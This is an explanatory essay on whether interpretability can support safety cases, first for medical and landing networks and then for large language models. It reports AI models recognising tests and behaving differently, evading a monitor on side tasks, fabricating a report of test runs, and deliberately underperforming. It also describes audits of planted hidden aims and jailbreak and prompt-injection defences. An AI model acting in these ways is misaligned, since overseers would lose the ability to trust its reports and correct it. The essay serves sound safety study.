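Explanations for users have drawn more debate in medicine than in aviation, because a doctor often has time to consider a network's advice before acting. In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanation methods offer false hope for decisions about individual patients. A heat map may highlight part of a lung on an X-ray, but it does not show whether the network responded to signs of pneumonia or to the outline of the heart. The doctor has to guess, and people tend to assume that the network used the feature they would have used. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thorough validation instead, and pointed out that doctors prescribe paracetamol because trials have shown that it works, even though its mechanism is not fully understood.

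Safety engineers have defended a narrower use of explanations. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) applies explanation methods to a system that advises when to take patients off a ventilator, and uses the results in a safety argument. It concludes that the methods are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety". This conclusion is compatible with much of the criticism, because Ghassemi and colleagues also accepted that explanations can help developers find faults in a model. The disagreement is mainly about whether a doctor can use an explanation to judge the advice for one patient.

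Randomised studies suggest that doctors usually cannot use explanations such as heat maps to spot a model's mistakes. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written case descriptions. Without help, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from an accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heat map came with it. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. When that advice came with heat maps, which highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance.

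In 2024, Prinster and colleagues tested how well 220 physicians read chest X-rays when given advice that was sometimes wrong. The advice came with explanations that either highlighted part of the image or showed similar images from earlier cases, much as a prototype network does. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 93% of the time with highlighting and 85% with similar cases. When it was wrong, they were right only about a quarter of the time with either. Highlighting also led them to accept advice more readily, whether or not it was correct.

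Both studies used prepared cases, so they do not measure harm to patients. Training might also teach clinicians to read explanations more critically. But the results weaken any safety case that relies on a doctor noticing a bad explanation and overruling the network. Pilots have even less time to do this. EASA likewise says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### Monitors, backups and restricted use

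The alternatives to interpretability also provide incomplete evidence. For example, verification can prove that a landing network's predicted runway corners are stable, but not that they are in the right place.

A runtime monitor can check a network's output without any knowledge of its inner workings. Engineers know the runway's real dimensions, so a program can reject four predicted corners that no camera position could produce. Valentin and colleagues argue that their monitor complements such checks because it also shows which familiar features are missing from the image. They did not compare it with other monitors on the same images, so it is unclear whether it catches errors that the others miss.

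Redundancy helps most when the two systems fail for different reasons. Suppose a network and its backup each fail once in 10,000 approaches. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. If the backup also fails in 1% of the cases in which the network fails, both fail together once in a million. Zhao and colleagues warn that a difficult input is likely to make both systems fail, and that engineers still have no settled way to calculate how reliable each must be. Interpretability could help, because finding that two networks rely on the same cue would be a reason to doubt that their failures are independent.

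Operators can also restrict the conditions in which they use a system. Zhao and colleagues describe putting a system into service under tight limits and relaxing them as evidence from operation builds up. A landing aid might at first be used only in good weather and at airports with conventional guidance equipment that the crew can fall back on. This is one of the most practical ways to reduce risk, but it gives up much of the benefit, since the landing aid was meant for airports without such equipment.

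None of these measures explains an error after it happens. EASA wants aircraft to record enough inputs and outputs to reconstruct what the system did before an accident, and it does not currently accept networks that keep learning in service. Investigators could therefore rerun the same network on the recorded image, edit the image, and switch off internal features one by one, all without time pressure. They might still find several explanations that fit, but they could test each one on the recorded failure.

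## Can interpretability support safety claims about general-purpose models?

The landing network has one task, and its makers can list the distances and angles at which it must work. No such list exists for a large language model, which customers use to write software, summarise medical notes and operate other programs. Nobody can write down the right output for every request. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

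Lee and colleagues describe how general-purpose models disrupt the usual pattern of a safety case. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Where there are no settled right answers, evaluators rely on comparisons, such as showing that the model is no worse than the system it replaces. A supplier may also update a model without telling a hospital that has built a product on it, which leaves the hospital with a safety case for the old model.

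Language models also raise concern about a different kind of failure. Besides making mistakes, a model might have a hidden aim, meaning a goal that its developers did not intend and that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal. The failure-rate calculations in the first section assumed that failures are as likely in testing as in use. That assumption is false if a model behaves well whenever its input looks like a test, and even three billion hours of testing without a failure would then be little evidence that the model is safe in use.

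### The case for looking inside

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he argues that training could produce a model that deceives people or seeks power, and that testing its behaviour would not reliably reveal this. He compares such testing to looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Internal activations seem much harder for a model to fake than answers, so a developer who could read the activations might catch the deception.

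Amodei wants a routine "brain scan" of models that is highly likely to find many kinds of fault, including a tendency to lie and weaknesses that let users bypass safeguards. In 2025 he expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for it to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

In November 2024, Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched what a safety case for a model capable of sabotage might contain, and based one version on mechanistic interpretability. For evidence from a model's internals to support the claim that it has no hidden aim, three things have to be true:

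- A model that pursues a hidden aim represents the aim, or a plan for reaching it, somewhere in its activations.
- The tool recognises that representation when it occurs.
- The tests include situations in which the model would act on the aim.

A plan with several steps plausibly has to be represented somewhere in the model. It is much harder to show that the interpretability tool would detect it and that the tests would trigger it.

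Evidence from internals plays a small part in the arguments Anthropic has published since then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that conflict with what the developers intended. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. This claim rests on experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to go wrong, a review of the training actually used, and an assessment of the finished models. Analysis of internals is one part of that assessment.

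Other claims, such as that models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, would hold even if a model had a hidden aim. Some recent evidence counts against that claim. In September 2026, Anthropic tested whether its new model Mythos 5.1 could carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. On one benchmark, the model succeeded in 22% of attempts when it worked without written reasoning. An April model had succeeded in 15% against the weaker monitor in use at the time. Anthropic does not consider its claim significantly weaker, but if models keep improving at this, the argument will have to rely more on evidence about their aims.

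### The case for modest expectations

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was the way to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he now argues that people who hold this view judge behavioural tests by a stricter standard than interpretability. Superposition and reconstruction errors limit what researchers can conclude about a model's internals, even if the model does nothing to hide them. Proving that a model has no deception circuit is especially hard, because a researcher who finds none may have missed one.

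One reader of the essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid this problem by running only that part and leaving out any deception circuit in the rest. Another reader replied that existing explanations covered at most 20–50% of the small parts of models they were meant to explain. A further reply was that even the "understood" part could carry unnoticed information in the exact sizes of its activations.

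Nanda recommends combining many imperfect safeguards. Developers can have a second model read a model's written reasoning, put the same question to many copies and compare the answers, or stage a fake opportunity to misbehave. Interpretability adds a check that may fail for different reasons from the others. Nanda relies more on written reasoning than some of his readers do. One of them expects future models to reason in a form that people cannot read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 gives this worry some support. The model was among the most capable Anthropic had tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains, which the company treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

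In late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that this ambitious work had made disappointing progress and that most existing techniques struggle with large models, long chains of reasoning and models that act on their own. The team now chooses practical tasks with measurable results, such as finding a goal that other researchers planted in a model, and tries the simplest methods first. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, summarises him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

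Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. A tool that reliably detects most problems would meet Anthropic's goal but could still fall far short of Nanda's rough standard for high reliability, which is a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

### What developers found before release

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of examining its models' internals before release. In September 2025, its researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised test scenarios as tests. They used steering, which shifts a model's activations in a chosen direction, to suppress its internal representation of being tested, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites this work as an example of a simple method outperforming complex ones.

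In April 2026, the same kind of experiment on Claude Mythos Preview increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in recent earlier models. *Section 4a*, an online summary of that model's system card, adds that representations of rule-breaking and concealment were active while the model did forbidden things, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour period of alignment tests before staff could use the model in tools that let it act on its own. In June, Anthropic reported similar signs that Mythos 5 was aware of breaking rules when it took reckless actions to complete a user's task.

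For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activation at one token into an English description. A Claude model searched conversations for places where these descriptions differed from what Mythos 5.1 had written, and people reviewed the patterns it found. In one conversation, Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had no way to run code. The description at that point included the phrase "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". Other patterns included misbehaving in what Mythos 5.1 represented as a test, and representing a user as having approved an action they had not approved. Anthropic judged that none of these patterns indicated significant misalignment.

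*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that such a tool can produce a false account of the model's reasoning, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to the description. In the browser game example, anyone reading the conversation could tell that the test runs were fictitious. The decoded text adds the claim that the model represented them as fictitious, and this claim is the hardest part to check.

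Mythos 5.2 followed in November. An automated investigator with interpretability tools examined test conversations, and another model scored how far Mythos 5.2's internal sense of being tested had shaped its behaviour. In 43% of conversations, the score was at least 6 out of 10, the level at which the evidence links that awareness to a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5, released in July, was 32%. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, an assessor cannot tell how much to discount good behaviour in tests.

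Little in the published reasoning suggests that these analyses changed a decision about release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 rated the risk from misalignment as "very low". The August risk report raised the rating to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, although Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. Anthropic describes four such incidents, in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The rating therefore changed because of how models behaved in an accidental real-world test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that "low" is still right for the November model, but complains that such ratings ultimately depend on "vibes".

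Developers do use a model's internals to make decisions once it is in use. In the public version of Mythos 5.1, a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) screens all traffic for cybersecurity content and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that it had deployed similar probes against misuse of its Gemini models. This is much easier than finding a hidden aim, because developers know what they are looking for and can collect thousands of examples.

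OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, relied more on the model's written reasoning. A monitor that read this reasoning flagged signs of deception in 2.1% of GPT-5's responses, compared with 4.8% for its predecessor, o3. This kind of evidence is easy to collect and read, but it misses anything relevant that the model doesn't write down.

### Finding a planted flaw

Researchers can measure how well these tools work by planting a flaw in a model and asking others to find it. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a model they trained to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One invented error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then asked four teams that knew nothing about this training to find out what was wrong with the model.

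Four teams tried to find a model's hidden aim. Three had the model's weights and training data, and they found it using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. Amodei cites an exercise of this kind as evidence that interpretability tools can be useful in practice. The result is weak evidence of how useful they are, because the successful teams also had the training data. It could also be due to chance, since even if access made no difference, a single failure would fall on the team with the least access one time in four.

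Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same problem to an AI agent equipped with auditing tools. The agent identified the aim in 13% of its investigations. Pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%.

A harder test came from the UK AI Security Institute in December 2025. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Tests of behaviour failed because the underperforming models imitated weaker models well. Probes of the activations were more promising, but the first team had trained in other behaviours that made the probes give wrong results. Retraining the models on a single correct example restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming, which could have caused false alarms.

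AuditBench, published in early 2026, is a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including secret political loyalties. The models do not admit to these behaviours when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used other models to generate a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent. How the researchers planted a behaviour also strongly affected whether the agent found it.

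These results support Nanda's view that interpretability is one useful method among several. They also show why reports of a success rate should describe the flaw, the investigator and the other evidence available.

### From "nothing found" to "nothing there"

Suppose an assessor thinks that 100 of every 1,000 models like the one under review have a dangerous hidden aim. A tool catches 80% of them and never raises a false alarm. It then passes 920 models, of which 20 are dangerous, so a model that passes still has a 2.2% chance of being dangerous. In general, if p is the chance before the scan and m is the tool's miss rate,

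chance after a clean scan = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

The assessor also needs evidence for the miss rate. The last column below shows how many planted flaws the tool must find in a row to give 95% confidence that it catches at least the stated share.

| Share of hidden aims caught | Chance of danger after a clean scan | Planted flaws found in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 9.7% | 1 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5 |
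| 80% | 2.2% | 14 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 29 |
| 99% | 0.11% | 299 |

The top row is for a dictionary that is far from complete. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. If a dangerous aim were no more likely to be in the dictionary than any other concept, the tool would catch 3% of such aims, and a clean scan would lower the chance of danger only from 10% to 9.7%. An aim would probably be easier to find if it influenced many of the model's actions, and could be harder to find if it was active only in rare circumstances.

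A long run of successes would establish the miss rate only for flaws like those in the trial. Researchers usually plant a flaw through a short period of extra training, but a real hidden aim might develop gradually and take a different form. The AuditBench results suggest that this difference matters. The tool may also perform worse on a newer model than on the one used to validate it, particularly if the newer model is better at hiding what it is doing.

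The choice of conversations also limits the conclusion. Anthropic applied its natural language autoencoder to conversations with Mythos 5.1 that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged. This selection is reasonable for investigating known problems, but it cannot reveal an aim that leaves the model's behaviour looking normal. The activations came from an early snapshot of the model, and later training could have changed its aims.

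A random sample can also miss rare behaviour. Anthropic checked 300 randomly chosen transcripts from automated cybersecurity tests for signs that Mythos 5.1 was deliberately underperforming, and found none. As with the 300 landing approaches in the third section, finding none in a sample of this size cannot rule out a rate just below 1%. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would have a 0.3% chance of appearing in a sample of 300.

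Repeated scanning also makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a faulty training process always produces dangerous models, and the scan misses 20% of them. A developer who retrains whenever a model fails the scan, for up to five attempts, has a 67% chance of obtaining a dangerous model that passes (1 − 0.8⁵), if the misses are independent. An assessor therefore needs to know how many earlier versions failed.

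A second method helps most if it fails in different cases from the first. If two methods each missed 20% of hidden aims independently, a model that passed both would have a 0.4% chance of being dangerous. If the second method missed half of the aims that the first one missed, the chance would be 1.1%. The best argument for including interpretability in a safety case is that it may catch some dangerous models that behave well in tests. But only trials of both methods on the same models can show how often they miss the same aims.

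A positive finding is easier to use, because developers can delay release while they investigate, and a false alarm costs only time.

### Guarantees for language models

Certified robustness avoids these problems by covering every input in a stated set, but for language models the sets are narrow. Lipschitz bounds are hard to establish for attention, and the guarantees described in earlier sections covered only tiny sentence classifiers or, for GPT-2 medium, very small disturbances.

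Some guarantees do not require analysing the model. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, which protects a filter that detects harmful requests. Attackers can sometimes fool such a filter by adding a string of apparently meaningless tokens to the end of a request. Erase-and-check removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and runs the filter on every version. It rejects the request if the filter flags any of them.

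If the attacker adds at most 20 tokens, one of the 21 versions is the original request, so the method catches every request that the filter would have caught without the addition. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this covers 10¹⁰⁰ possible additions of 20 tokens. Kumar and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 as the filter and certified detection of 92% of the harmful requests in their tests.

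The method can also reject harmless requests, because a question like "How do I build a bomb disposal robot?" looks much worse without its last few words. Kumar and colleagues' filter still accepted 94% of safe requests. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere instead of only at the end, the method would have to check far more versions of the prompt, about 7 × 10²⁰ for a prompt of 100 tokens with up to 20 insertions.

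The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewords the request, spreads it over several messages or translates it into another language. To cover these, someone would have to define every text with the same harmful purpose, which is as difficult as defining every image that contains a pedestrian. The guarantee also applies only to the filter, so it does not rule out a model acting harmfully in response to an innocent request.

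Developers therefore rely on attempted attacks to test the most capable models. Anthropic hired or invited testers to try to break the safeguards on the public version of Mythos 5.1 and concluded that doing so was "extremely difficult, though not impossible". The model was also Anthropic's most robust so far on an external test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Both results cover only the attacks that people tried, so neither puts a limit on what a new attack could achieve.
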